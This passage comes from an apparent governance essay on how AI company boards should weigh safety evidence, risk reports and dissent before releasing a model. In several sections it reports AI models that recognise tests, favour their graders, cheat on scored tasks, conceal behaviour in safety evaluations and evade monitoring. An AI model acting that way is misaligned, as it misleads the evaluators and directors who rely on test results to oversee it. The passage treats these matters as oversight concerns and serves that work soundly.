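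At a rate of 1%, one million hostile attempts would produce about 10,000 successes. The 1% figure is the upper limit consistent with the evidence, and the true rate could be far lower. At a rate of 0.1%, there would still be about a 74% chance that all 300 test attempts would fail, but a million real attempts would produce about 1,000 successes. To lower the upper limit to one success per million attempts, the company would need about three million failures in a row.

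The average also doesn't show how much repeated attempts raise the chance of success. At a 1% success rate, someone who makes 69 independent attempts has about an even chance of succeeding at least once.

This calculation assumes that the 300 attempts are a random sample of the attacks the model will face, which they almost certainly are not. Real attackers learn from failures and concentrate on the weakest point they find. Once one attacker discovers a method that works, others can copy it, and the success rate for that method may jump from near zero to near 100%, which no number of failures by other methods would have predicted.

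The 300 attempts may not be independent either. If the testers tried ten methods and reworded each one 30 times, they may have learned little more than they would from ten attempts. When ten independent attempts all fail, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 26%.

The calculation may overstate the risk. Most people who try to misuse the model may be less skilled than the testers, and so succeed less often. The company might also ban an account after several suspicious requests. And a successful bypass could produce a wrong or useless answer, so 10,000 bypasses could leave fewer than 10,000 people with a working recipe.

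For these reasons, directors should put limited weight on the count. They would learn more from how many different methods the testers tried and how skilled the best tester was. It would be even better to ask how many hours a capable attacker needed to find a reliable bypass or, if none was found, how many hours the attacker spent trying.

### Models that recognise a test

The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in testing as after release. If a model acts more carefully when its input looks like a test, even three million clean results could be misleading. This is less of a problem for tests of filters that work separately from the model than for tests of whether the model deceives people.

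In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested whether four models would sabotage safety research when acting as research assistants in simulated work at an AI lab. They also tested whether the models could distinguish these scenarios from real use. Directors should want both results together, because a finding of no sabotage means more if the model could not tell it was in a simulation.

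Apollo Research also reports in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that, in its earlier work with OpenAI, a model's awareness of evaluation and oversight affected how it behaved. In the same body of work, models increasingly favoured their graders' preferences over users' instructions as reinforcement learning, a form of training, continued. That is worrying for a board because the people who produce its test results are also grading the model.

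Models can also cheat in tests of ability, for instance by exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored. METR tried to measure how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, and found that the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. A board that saw only one number would not know this, so it should see the result both with cheating counted as success and with cheating counted as failure.

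In the trade press, Callahan (2026) goes further, reporting in *GPT-5.6 Can Game Its Safety Evaluations. The Government Cleared It Anyway* that Apollo Research, METR and the UK institute all found evidence that GPT-5.6 actively concealed its behaviour in safety tests. Directors should ask for the evaluators' own reports before relying on such a claim, but they should not ignore it, since each evaluator could presumably confirm or correct it in a short call.

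Testers have partial remedies, such as building scenarios from real work and reading the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test. None of these guarantees that a model has behaved naturally, but directors can at least find out whether anyone checked.

### Evaluators inside the labs

An outsider who spends months inside a company can see far more than one who receives a finished model. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and compared them to resident bank examiners. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, although it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

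A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Its protocols also cover conflicts of interest, including disclosures and cooling-off periods.

The terms vary. Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls. It can publicly explain the conditions and limits on its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay to review how well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well without doing what the developer wanted).

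Altman promised "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than he had promised. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) agrees that the pilot falls short of the pledge, but praises the choice of partners and notes that OpenAI acted voluntarily.

Anthropic's arrangement seems better at finding dangers that nobody thought to put in a contract. OpenAI's narrower scopes make it easier for directors to tell what each evaluator covered, and directors hear from four organisations with different skills. But some dangers could fall outside all four scopes, so someone at OpenAI should show the board a list of important risks that no outside assessor is examining. Neither company's board should treat the presence of evaluators as approval of the next model,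 since a review of internal tests may finish long before that model exists.

Publication rights help directors as well as the public. If an evaluator can publish, managers have less to gain by keeping its criticism from the board. METR had weaker rights when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, because OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. Directors who read only the published version of an evaluator's report could miss something important. METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report, for example, drew on examples that the public version left out.

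A company has good reasons to keep some test details from the public, especially about biological weapons. Those reasons seldom apply to its own directors, who should receive the full report or at least speak to the evaluator directly. If that is impractical, they can ask the evaluator to state whether the redactions removed anything important to its conclusions. METR made such a statement in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR said the redactions had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

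Outside testing still depends on what the company is trying to prove. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes such assessments as a way to confirm the company's safety claims or add evidence for them, and to protect against blind spots. Protection against blind spots is more useful to a board, and it requires letting the outsider choose at least some of the tests.

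### Can directors rely on evaluations that AI carries out?

AI models can now write tests, attack other models and grade the answers. No Delaware court appears to have decided whether section 141(e) protects directors who rely on that work.

Section 141(b) requires every director to be a "natural person", while section 141(e) covers reports from "any other person". The difference suggests that an expert need not be human, which makes sense because boards often rely on accounting firms and investment banks. But the law generally treats a company as a person and does not treat software as one. If the company put a model's report straight into the board packet, the directors would probably not be relying on an expert in the statute's sense.

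Directors could argue instead that the test logs are company records. It would be simpler for an employee to check the results and present them, since the statute covers reports from employees. This works only if the employee has actually checked. A manager who forwards an AI's summary without reading the results is in much the same position as Van Gorkom describing an agreement he had not read.

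Directors should therefore ask who is responsible for the evaluation and how much of it that person examined. An expert could regrade a random sample of answers to estimate how often the AI grader misses successful attacks. If it misses half of them, the upper limit for the sample release doubles from 1% to 2%. The expert should also check whether the grader is closely related to the model being tested, because the two may share blind spots.

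### What the sample board can rely on

The directors in the sample release can rely on their staff for the number of attempts and the lack of successes, unless they know of a reason to doubt them. They can hardly rely on the outside evaluator's findings, because management has told them which version the evaluator tested and for how long, but not what it found. They should invite the evaluator to speak to them for half an hour without management in the room.

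Directors should also ask what result would have stopped the launch. If nobody can say, the company ran 300 attempts without deciding what would count as failure. If one successful attempt would have stopped it, the directors should find out when the company set that limit and whether anyone excluded a borderline case.

Ten days is enough to repeat the most important tests on the final version, though not to run another full evaluation. The company could also give two skilled outsiders a week to attack the safeguards by any method they like. If the outsiders got through on the third day, the board would learn that the safeguards can be beaten, which the 300 failures had not shown. If they failed, the directors would have much better evidence for a yes vote, though they still would not know that the model was safe.

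## What a risk report must tell the board

Even if the two skilled outsiders fail to beat the sample model's safeguards, the directors still have to decide whether to launch. For that they need a risk report that includes a judgment of how the model could cause serious harm, how likely that harm is, and whether another course would be better than launching in ten days.

### Deriving the contents from materiality

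No Delaware court appears to have applied *Brehm*'s definition of material facts to an AI risk report, so the list below is based on analogy. In a workable version of the test, a fact is material if a different answer could reasonably change a director's vote.

The report has to start from scenarios, because the same test result means different things in each. The 300 failed attacks are somewhat reassuring about the risk from a student with an ordinary account, but almost irrelevant to the risk that a group steals the weights and runs the model without its filters, or that the model sabotages the company's own safety research.

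Directors need separate figures for the likelihood and severity of each scenario. A 1% chance of an attack that kills ten people and a one-in-a-million chance of an attack that kills 100,000 both come to 0.1 expected deaths, yet a sensible board might accept the first risk and refuse the second. The figures should be ranges, with a note of who produced them and what evidence would change them. Many will be little better than informed guesses, but the word "low" also rests on a guess, and nobody can check it because one director may take "low" to mean one in a hundred and another one in a million.

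A description of safeguards is of limited use to a board unless it includes their known failures. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that 133 million exchanges with contractors had run without its bioweapon filters (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). The gap lasted eleven months, and the company had not noticed it earlier, according to a security blogger's post (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic then downgraded the verdict it had given itself in February. Anyone who relied on that earlier verdict would have overestimated the filters' coverage.

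The staff who write the report should weigh the threats against the safeguards and state how much risk they think remains. Otherwise each director has to work this out alone from the figures during a two-hour meeting.

The report should describe the model's benefits as precisely as its risks. Directors need to know what this model can do that the company's current one can't, who would gain, and how much of the gain would remain if only vetted customers had access for the first three months. They learn little of this from a paragraph about AI curing diseases.

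A risk report must tell the board the alternatives to launching, because a director can't judge whether a launch is wise without knowing what else the company could do. Management can easily leave them out, since it has usually settled on a launch before it writes to the board. The information is plainly available, and Sharma notes that Anthropic's prospectus lists delaying a release, restricting access and withholding a model from general use as possible results of its assessments. The Disney court likewise described a careful committee as one that would have seen a figure for each foreseeable outcome.

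Finally, the report should specify what would make the company restrict or withdraw the model. The company should decide this before launch, because afterwards it will have customers who depend on the model and staff who would rather explain away a warning sign than act on it.

### How Anthropic's reports compare with that list

Anthropic's risk reports are the fullest published example. Section 3.3 of its safety framework requires each report to cover which threats the company chose to consider and why, the test results for each model, and the safeguards and how well they work. Anthropic must then assess the "absolute risk" that remains for each threat, give an overall assessment, and explain whether the benefits justify the risks.

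The report must also cover past lapses or changes in safeguards, decisions made between reports to start using risky models inside the company, and missed safety goals. This may be the most useful part for directors, because it helps them judge how far to trust the rest.

Section 3.3 does not require Anthropic to compare a launch with a delay or a restricted release, quantify likelihood, or name the events that would lead it to withdraw a model. This is reasonable because the reports describe the company's whole position on catastrophic risk, not the case for releasing one product. But a board voting on a release would need a supplement that does all three.

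When a risk report gives likelihoods in words instead of numbers, directors can reasonably draw very different estimates from it. The misalignment section of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) considers models that work against their developer's intentions. It makes a chain of claims, including that severe, pervasive, undetected misalignment is "very unlikely" and that, if it existed, the company would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. A director who reads these as 1% and 75% gets a 0.25% chance that such misalignment exists and the company fails to prevent a catastrophe. A director who reads them as 5% and 60% gets 2%, which is eight times as high.

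In its report, Anthropic lists the ways it could be wrong. Its models might have stronger hidden abilities or recognise tests more often than it believes, and their abilities might change suddenly as it trains larger ones. Directors should read that page early because it is the closest thing in the report to a list of questions for management.

### When the board receives the report

Each report covers Anthropic's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. Reports can be up to six months apart, so the evidence in the latest one can be about seven months old when the next appears. The August report was published on August 14 and covered the models as of July 15, so it would give a board only background on a model that finishes training in October.

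The public version omits some material for reasons that include trade secrets, privacy and public safety. Anthropic must disclose that each redaction exists, and at least 200 employees receive the complete text. Under the policy, the board receives "the underlying Risk Report", which presumably means the complete text. Directors should confirm this, because a redacted copy would give them less information than those employees have.

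Outside review is compulsory only when a report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the public version omits information that an outside researcher would need. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also ask for a review. The conditions for these reviews are good. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and their organisation should not depend entirely on companies like Anthropic. They comment on the report's reasoning, redactions and conclusion, and Anthropic may restrict what they publish only to protect confidential information.

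The timetable is weaker because Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and the trust, then asks them to comment within 30 days.

| Latest day under the policy | Event |
|---|---|
| Day 0 | The board and the trust receive the report, which the officers have already approved |
| Day 7 | The outside reviewer receives it |
| Day 37 | The reviewer's comments are due |

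Directors may therefore have the company's assessment and its staff's comments for up to 37 days without a finished outside review. Even the 30 days is only a request. Anthropic says it will try to have the outside review finished before the board's own, and may later require this. It should require it at least for any report on which a release depends. The directors in the sample release have ten days, so under this timetable they would vote almost four weeks before the outside reviewer's comments arrived.

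Actual reviews have taken longer than a month. METR published its comments on two sections of the August report 67 and 83 days after the report came out. Those reviews may not have fallen under the policy's formal process, but they suggest that a month is optimistic for reviewing 186 pages.

### What the 2026 reports concluded

In its first report, in February, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research and development was very low. METR (2026) reviewed that section in May and agreed with the conclusion, but found the evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". The argument also did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research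 before fully automating it.

METR agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests. Based on the February report alone, it would probably have disagreed. So directors who relied on that report reached the right answer without good grounds. Being right would not help them much in a dispute over the duty of care, since courts judge a decision by what directors knew when they made it.

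In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" and attributed the change to cybersecurity incidents involving its models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). A board that looked only at launches would have missed Model 2, an unreleased model revealed in the same report, which was more capable than any Anthropic had released and which its staff already used heavily.

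The incidents show how quickly a report can become incomplete. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into other organisations' systems three times during hacking tests. An evaluation partner had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case in September. The first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed it, and staff noticed the gap in August while collecting transcripts for METR. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. The outside review helped even before the reviewers examined the evidence, because staff had to assemble it again.

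Anthropic was also less sure about automated research than it had been. ai.rud.is points out that the company's best task-based tests were no longer informative because the models did so well on them. Anthropic judged that it had not yet crossed its threshold, which requires roughly a doubling in the pace of AI progress that automation could plausibly explain. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

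If METR meant the threshold in the policy, the disagreement matters in practice because crossing that threshold can make outside review compulsory. Anthropic itself decides whether it has crossed the threshold. A board should want to make that decision, or at least hear the arguments against management's conclusion.

### METR's October review of the misalignment section

METR's review of the misalignment section, published on October 20, is the most useful of these documents for a director because the reviewers agree with Anthropic's rating but reject much of the support for it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the August report for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it redacted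 nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or its training of the models to behave well. A board needs to know this because a finding of low risk based on limited capabilities is no evidence about a later model that is much better at hiding what it does. A finding based on tested safeguards might stay valid for longer.

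Jurkovic and colleagues found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. A director learns little from a finding of low risk if the methods would usually miss a high one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a director initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk is high, and that the company's methods return "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low and 70% of the time when it is high. After reading "low", the director should still think there is about a 7.6% chance that the risk is high. If the methods missed a high risk only 5% of the time, the figure would fall to about 0.6%.

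The examples left out of the public version led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The redactions therefore made the company look safer than the full record did. This may not have been intentional, since companies often have good reason to keep details of how a monitor fails private.

METR later had the same difficulty on a larger scale in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster, which is no reason to withhold the evidence from its own directors.

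### What a director holding both documents should do

Anthropic and METR both thought the risk was low, but METR's review gives a specific reason to doubt part of the staff's argument. A director who compared only the ratings would miss this. A director who has read the review can still rely on the rating, since the outside experts agreed with it, but the law on reliance makes it harder to justify relying on Anthropic's claims about alignment and monitoring without asking further questions.

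The director should first ask for the withheld examples, then ask management to answer METR's criticisms in writing, saying which it accepts and what it will change. Management's answer may be persuasive, since METR described its own review as light and Anthropic's staff know their monitoring better than someone who has read one document about it.

More importantly, because the agreement depends on limited capabilities, the board should ask management to name the abilities that would end it, such as completing a long task while evading the company's monitors, and to return to the board when a model in training shows them. Otherwise, management could repeat the "low" rating in the next report for a reason that no longer holds.

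None of this requires the directors to stop a release. A court would probably not treat METR's review as a red flag in the *Caremark* sense, because the review found low risk and no lawbreaking. But directors who received it and asked no questions would struggle to explain later why they had trusted the monitoring.

### The marginal-risk argument

A risk report may recommend release on the grounds that rivals' models already pose the same danger. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, sums up this marginal-risk argument as "you should see the other guy". The argument depends on several premises, and a board should ask for evidence on each.

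A company that argues its release adds little risk is assuming that a rival's model offers the same dangerous help, or soon will. If the rival's model is already public, the company can test this by putting the same questions to both models, but it has to guess about an unreleased one. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that in many cases it "will not have enough information" about competitors to know which of its commitments apply.

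The next premise, which people often assume without noticing, is that an attacker would use the company's model instead of the rival's. Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance of getting usable help from the rival's model and a 1% chance from the company's. If the attacker can try both and the chances are independent, the combined chance is 1 − (0.98 × 0.99), or about 3%. The release adds almost a full percentage point, nearly as much as if the rival's model did not exist. It adds close to nothing only if attackers stopped by the rival's safeguards would also fail with the company's model, or if the rival's model already helps anyone who asks. The argument is therefore strongest when an equally capable model can be downloaded without working safeguards.

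The argument also assumes that the rival will act the same way whatever the company does. Sometimes that is true, but a rival may be hurrying because it expects the company to launch. Each developer can then cite the others to justify its own release, and all of them release models that none would have released alone. Even if each developer adds a risk that looks small beside the total, the total grows with every launch. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this by requiring the company to acknowledge significant absolute risks in its reports, even where its own contribution is limited.

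The best case for the argument is that a careful developer that paused alone would leave the frontier to less careful ones. Anthropic warns in its policy that "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and that the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research on the strongest models. Dario Amodei makes a related case in a reply to the critic Nathan Calvin, reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He wants Anthropic to raise standards by example, and says its example has far more influence when the company is at the frontier. He points to its support for SB 53 and its strict biological safeguards, both of which he says were commercially costly.

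That is a serious reason for a developer to stay in business, but a much weaker reason to launch a particular model next week instead of next quarter. A company that delays one product by 90 days is still in business, and directors should notice if management uses the argument for staying in business to defend a launch date.

Critics also object that the marginal risk argument can become an excuse for accepting the situation it describes. The LessWrong post *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) argues that a company which builds dangerous technology because others would do it anyway takes on a greater duty to "*change the circumstances*". Anthropic's policy takes a similar position on paper. If the company relies on marginal risk when industry-wide risk is high, its report must describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

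The policy also limits the argument. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It must also delay if necessary to match competitors when it has strong evidence that all of them have good safeguards. These limits are sensible, but neither applies when the evidence about rivals is poor, as it usually will be. A board could instead require management to produce evidence about the rival before using the argument.

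Directors should see the absolute risk first and the comparison with rivals separately. Blue Bell's directors would have learned little about their own ice cream from hearing that another company's was contaminated too.

### An outcome table for the sample release

Sharma wants boards to estimate before a launch what a 90-day delay would cost, as a stress test and not a recommendation to pause. If the company could not survive a delay that long, its promise to hold back a dangerous model is worth little, and the directors should find this out months before they need to act on that promise. Sharma would include the effect on the company's forecasts to investors, which may put the most pressure on a chief executive.

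The table below gives figures for such a delay, and for a restricted launch, for the sample release. All the figures are invented and cover the next 12 months. "Catastrophic misuse" means that the model gives essential help to a biological attack that kills at least 1,000 people. Under both of the slower options, an outside evaluator uses the 90 days for a full evaluation, and the company fixes the problems the evaluator finds.

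| | Launch in ten days | Vetted customers for 90 days, then everyone | Delay 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.0 billion | $3.5 billion | $2.8 billion |
| Computing cost | $1.8 billion | $1.7 billion | $1.6 billion |
| Revenue less computing | $2.2 billion | $1.8 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Chance of catastrophic misuse, best estimate | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Plausible range | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 200 | 1 in 25,000 to 1 in 250 |
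| What would stop or reverse the launch | A repeatable bypass of the biological safeguards | The same, or a failed evaluation before general release | A failed evaluation before any release |

A 90-day delay costs $1 billion. Most of that is missed sales, and about $200 million is revenue from customers who leave for the rival. The computing bill hardly falls, because the company has already reserved the capacity.

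This comparison assumes that a catastrophe would destroy the company, which is worth $200 billion. On the best estimates, launching now carries an expected loss of $200 million, and restricting access halves it. Restricting access saves $100 million in expected losses but gives up $400 million in income, so launching now looks better. At the top of the range, where the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 100, restricting access saves $1 billion in expected losses and still gives up $400 million in income. The two options break even at a chance of 1 in 250, which is well inside the range.

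So the best estimate alone would have misled the board. If the directors give the best estimate a 50% chance of being right and each end of the range a 25% chance, the average chance of a catastrophe after an immediate launch is about 0.3%, three times the best estimate, mostly because of the top of the range. Launching now would still be the better choice, but only by about $100 million, and a slightly different guess about revenue could erase that.

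A full delay does worse than restricted access throughout the range because it costs another $600 million and lowers the risk only a little further. That result depends on the company's ability to vet its customers, so the directors should ask how it would vet them. If customers only had to fill in a form and provide a credit card, the figures in the middle column should be much closer to those in the left column.

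So far the calculation counts only losses to the company, which cannot lose more than the $200 billion it is worth. An attack that killed a million people would cost its stockholders no more than one just large enough to ruin the company. Directors of an ordinary corporation might consider only these losses, but the sample company is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must also weigh the deaths an attack would cause. The first two options are so close that this should be enough to favour restricted access.

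Directors could read the same table and choose differently, and a court would probably respect any of the three choices if the directors had considered the figures honestly. Disagreement about the range is more useful, because someone chose 1 in 100 as its upper end, and the two reviewers who objected in writing may think the real chance is higher.

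## Dissenting views and bad news that must reach the board

The two reviewers who objected to the sample release may have better grounds for their estimate of the danger than whoever chose the figures in the outcome table. The directors need to hear from them if their objections are material. No Delaware court appears to have ruled on an objection by an AI researcher, so whether these objections are material depends on *Brehm*'s general definition of a material fact.

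An objection often contains a fact the directors lack, for instance that nobody tried a certain kind of attack on the safeguards. The disagreement itself can also be material. If management says the safeguards are strong and the company's best virologist thinks they are weak, a director would want to know that before voting, even if management has a good reply. Trans Union's directors might have asked Romans more questions if they had known that almost all the senior managers opposed the sale.

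Many objections are not material. For example, a reviewer may object to the launch date because of workload, or raise a weakness that the risk report already describes in detail.

### What officers must tell the board

In 2015 John Haley was chairman and chief executive of Towers Watson, a consulting firm that had agreed to merge with Willis, an insurance broker. Towers stockholders thought the terms were poor, so Haley went back to Willis to renegotiate them. A large Willis stockholder had sent him a proposal that could raise his pay at the merged company about fivefold. Stockholders alleged that Haley did not tell his own board about the proposal, according to *City of Fort Myers General Employees' Pension Fund v. Haley*, a summary of the case by the law firm Potter Anderson.

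The Court of Chancery dismissed the claim, reasoning that the directors already expected Haley to earn more for running a bigger company. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed in 2020. It used *Brehm*'s definition of material facts and found it reasonable to infer that the directors would have considered the proposal significant in evaluating the deal. They could have watched the negotiations more closely or sent someone else to negotiate.

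So directors may know in general terms that something exists and still lack a material fact about it. The sample board knows that two objections exist, much as the Towers board knew that Haley would get a raise. *Haley* is also a reason to ask whoever presents a model to the board whether their bonus depends on launching it by a certain date.

Haley was accused of keeping quiet, but the executives of Macmillan, a publishing company, gave their board false information. When the investor Robert Bass bought about 7.5% of the company in 1987, they described him to the directors as a "greenmailer", someone who buys shares to make the company pay a premium to get rid of him. Much of what they said about Bass was untrue, and the trial judge found that it "served more to propagandize the board than to enlighten it".

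The board later set up a committee of outside directors to assess a restructuring that would have given the executives control of part of the company. Its bank had already spent more than 500 hours working on the plan with those executives, who did not tell the committee. One outside director testified that he would have had "serious doubts" about the bank's independence if he had known.

After a court blocked the restructuring, Macmillan held an auction between the publisher Robert Maxwell and the buyout firm KKR, whose offer would have given senior managers up to 20% of the new company. Edward Evans, Macmillan's chief executive, secretly told KKR what Maxwell had bid, and the directors did not know this when they chose KKR. Moore (1989), in *Mills Acquisition Co. v. Macmillan, Inc.*, struck down the agreement that favoured KKR and called the executives' silence at the board meeting "a fraud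 upon the board".

Evans stood to gain personally from the sale of a whole company, so the case differs greatly from an ordinary product launch. But it supports a narrower point about releases: an officer who shows directors 300 failed attacks and omits a successful one has misled them, even if every slide is accurate.

*Haley* and *Macmillan* both involved decisions that a board was about to make. Laster (2023) explained in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* that officers must also report upward when no vote is coming. David Fairhurst ran human resources at McDonald's from 2015 to 2019. Stockholders alleged that he had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment, including two rounds of complaints to a federal agency and a strike by workers in ten cities, and that he had harassed employees himself. Fairhurst argued that only directors owe a duty of oversight.

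Laster held that officers also owe the duty of oversight. Boards meet perhaps six to ten times a year and depend on officers for information, so the directors' duty would achieve little if officers had no obligation to gather that information and pass it on. An officer must deal with red flags or report them upward. To hold an officer liable, a stockholder must prove bad faith, as with directors.

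The duty generally covers only the officer's own area. At an AI developer, the head of safety would have to act on a report that a tester had bypassed the biological safeguards, while the head of sales usually would not. Laster made an exception for prominent warnings and wrote that an officer with credible evidence of lawbreaking cannot dismiss it as "not in my area". A warning that a launch would break SB 53 might therefore oblige any officer who received it to speak up.

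As the company's agents, officers must also make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that they know, or should know, the company would want. An officer who fails to do so is liable only for gross negligence or disloyalty, according to an earlier ruling that Laster cites. That standard probably protects an officer who loses track of a complaint about a minor test, but an officer who receives a virologist's warning a week before the vote and never opens it would be harder to defend.

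Most researchers are not officers, so these rulings matter mainly for the managers who receive their objections.

### When the officer is at fault and the board is not

A board may have told an officer to set up a reporting system, or reasonably believed that one existed. Laster reasoned that if the officer failed to do the job, the directors could hold the officer accountable without being liable for poor oversight themselves, as long as they had not knowingly neglected their own duties. They could also say they had relied in good faith on what the officer told them.

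Directors accused of breaching the duty of care would argue that a fact hidden by a trusted officer was not reasonably available to them. This defence is weaker if they never asked. Macmillan's outside directors had let Evans choose both the committee and its advisers, and the Delaware Supreme Court criticised them for passivity even though the executives had deceived them.

The McDonald's case ended well for everyone accused of poor oversight. JD Supra reports that five weeks after the ruling on officers, the court dismissed the claims against the directors because the stockholders had not adequately alleged that they acted in bad faith. Once the problem came to the directors' attention, they held a special committee meeting on it, and management brought in outside experts, revised its policies and expanded training.

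The same day, the court also dismissed the claim against Fairhurst. Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald's Derivative Lawsuit on Demand Futility Grounds* (2023) explains that the decision to sue an officer on the company's behalf belongs to the board. Stockholders can make that decision instead only if they show that the board could not decide impartially. The law firm adds that the dismissal raises questions about the January ruling's weight as precedent.

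If an officer hides a safety objection from the board, the directors are unlikely to be liable, so they usually keep control over whether the company sues the officer. The officer therefore has more to fear from the board than from stockholders. Directors can use this by telling officers in advance that withholding a serious safety objection is grounds for dismissal.

### What OpenAI's directors did not learn

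In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Three of the four directors who had voted him out then left the board. The nonprofit had no stockholders who could sue, so no court ruled on what Altman owed the directors, but the dispute led to unusually detailed accounts of what they had and had not heard.

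Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said on the *TED AI Show* podcast in May 2024 that the board "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" when the product launched in November 2022. She also said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, which made it almost impossible for the board to know how well those processes were working.

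*The Optimist* (2025), Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, gives an example. In the winter of 2022 Altman told the board that a safety panel run jointly with Microsoft had approved three contested additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for the evidence and found that the panel had approved only one. Around the same time, Microsoft began testing GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval. Nobody mentioned the test during a six-hour board meeting, and the independent directors heard about it only because an employee stopped one of them in a hallway afterward.

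OpenAI disputes the broader picture. The law firm WilmerHale, which the company hired to review Altman's dismissal, interviewed dozens of people and examined more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, WilmerHale found that the directors acted because of a breakdown in trust, not out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that they were entitled to dismiss Altman, but that his conduct did not require it. They had acted in a hurry, according to the summary, without a full inquiry or a chance for him to respond.

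Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, the new directors who oversaw the review, replied to Toner in *The Economist*. They pointed out that ChatGPT began as a research project and used a model that had been available for more than eight months. Altman said he strongly disagreed with Toner's recollection.

The point about the older model is fair, and a board could reasonably have left such a launch to management. But it bears more on whether the launch was dangerous than on whether the directors knew about it. The safety approvals matter more because, if Hagey's account is right, the directors had wrong information about whether the company was following its own procedure, and one of them discovered this by asking for a document.

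Ilya Sutskever, who was OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, testified about the same period in October 2025, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. He had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He sent it only to the independent directors, because he thought Altman would find a way to shut the discussion down if he learned of it. He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year.

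Sutskever's testimony also gives reasons for caution. Much of the memo relied on material from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, and he had not checked some of its claims with the people they concerned. He said he had since learned how important firsthand knowledge is. A board that receives such a memo should ask for the underlying records and hear the other side before it acts. WilmerHale found that the directors had failed to do roughly this.

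Sutskever sat on the board and was entitled to raise a concern at any meeting. If he waited a year to raise one, a researcher three levels below the chief executive may never do so.

### The dismissals of October 2026

On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press (2026) reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

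The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts who is right. A developer has secrets worth protecting, including ways around its own safeguards, and a well-meaning employee can break a sensible rule. Either way, a researcher who watched three colleagues lose their jobs may keep the next objection vague, or raise it only in conversation, so that no record of it reaches the board.

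Directors should therefore be careful about how they interpret a drop in objections. If staff filed 12 written objections to releases between July and September but only two between October and December, the models may have become safer, or staff may have become more afraid to object. The board could compare the number of objections before and after the dismissals, and have someone from outside management interview a sample of the safety staff in confidence.

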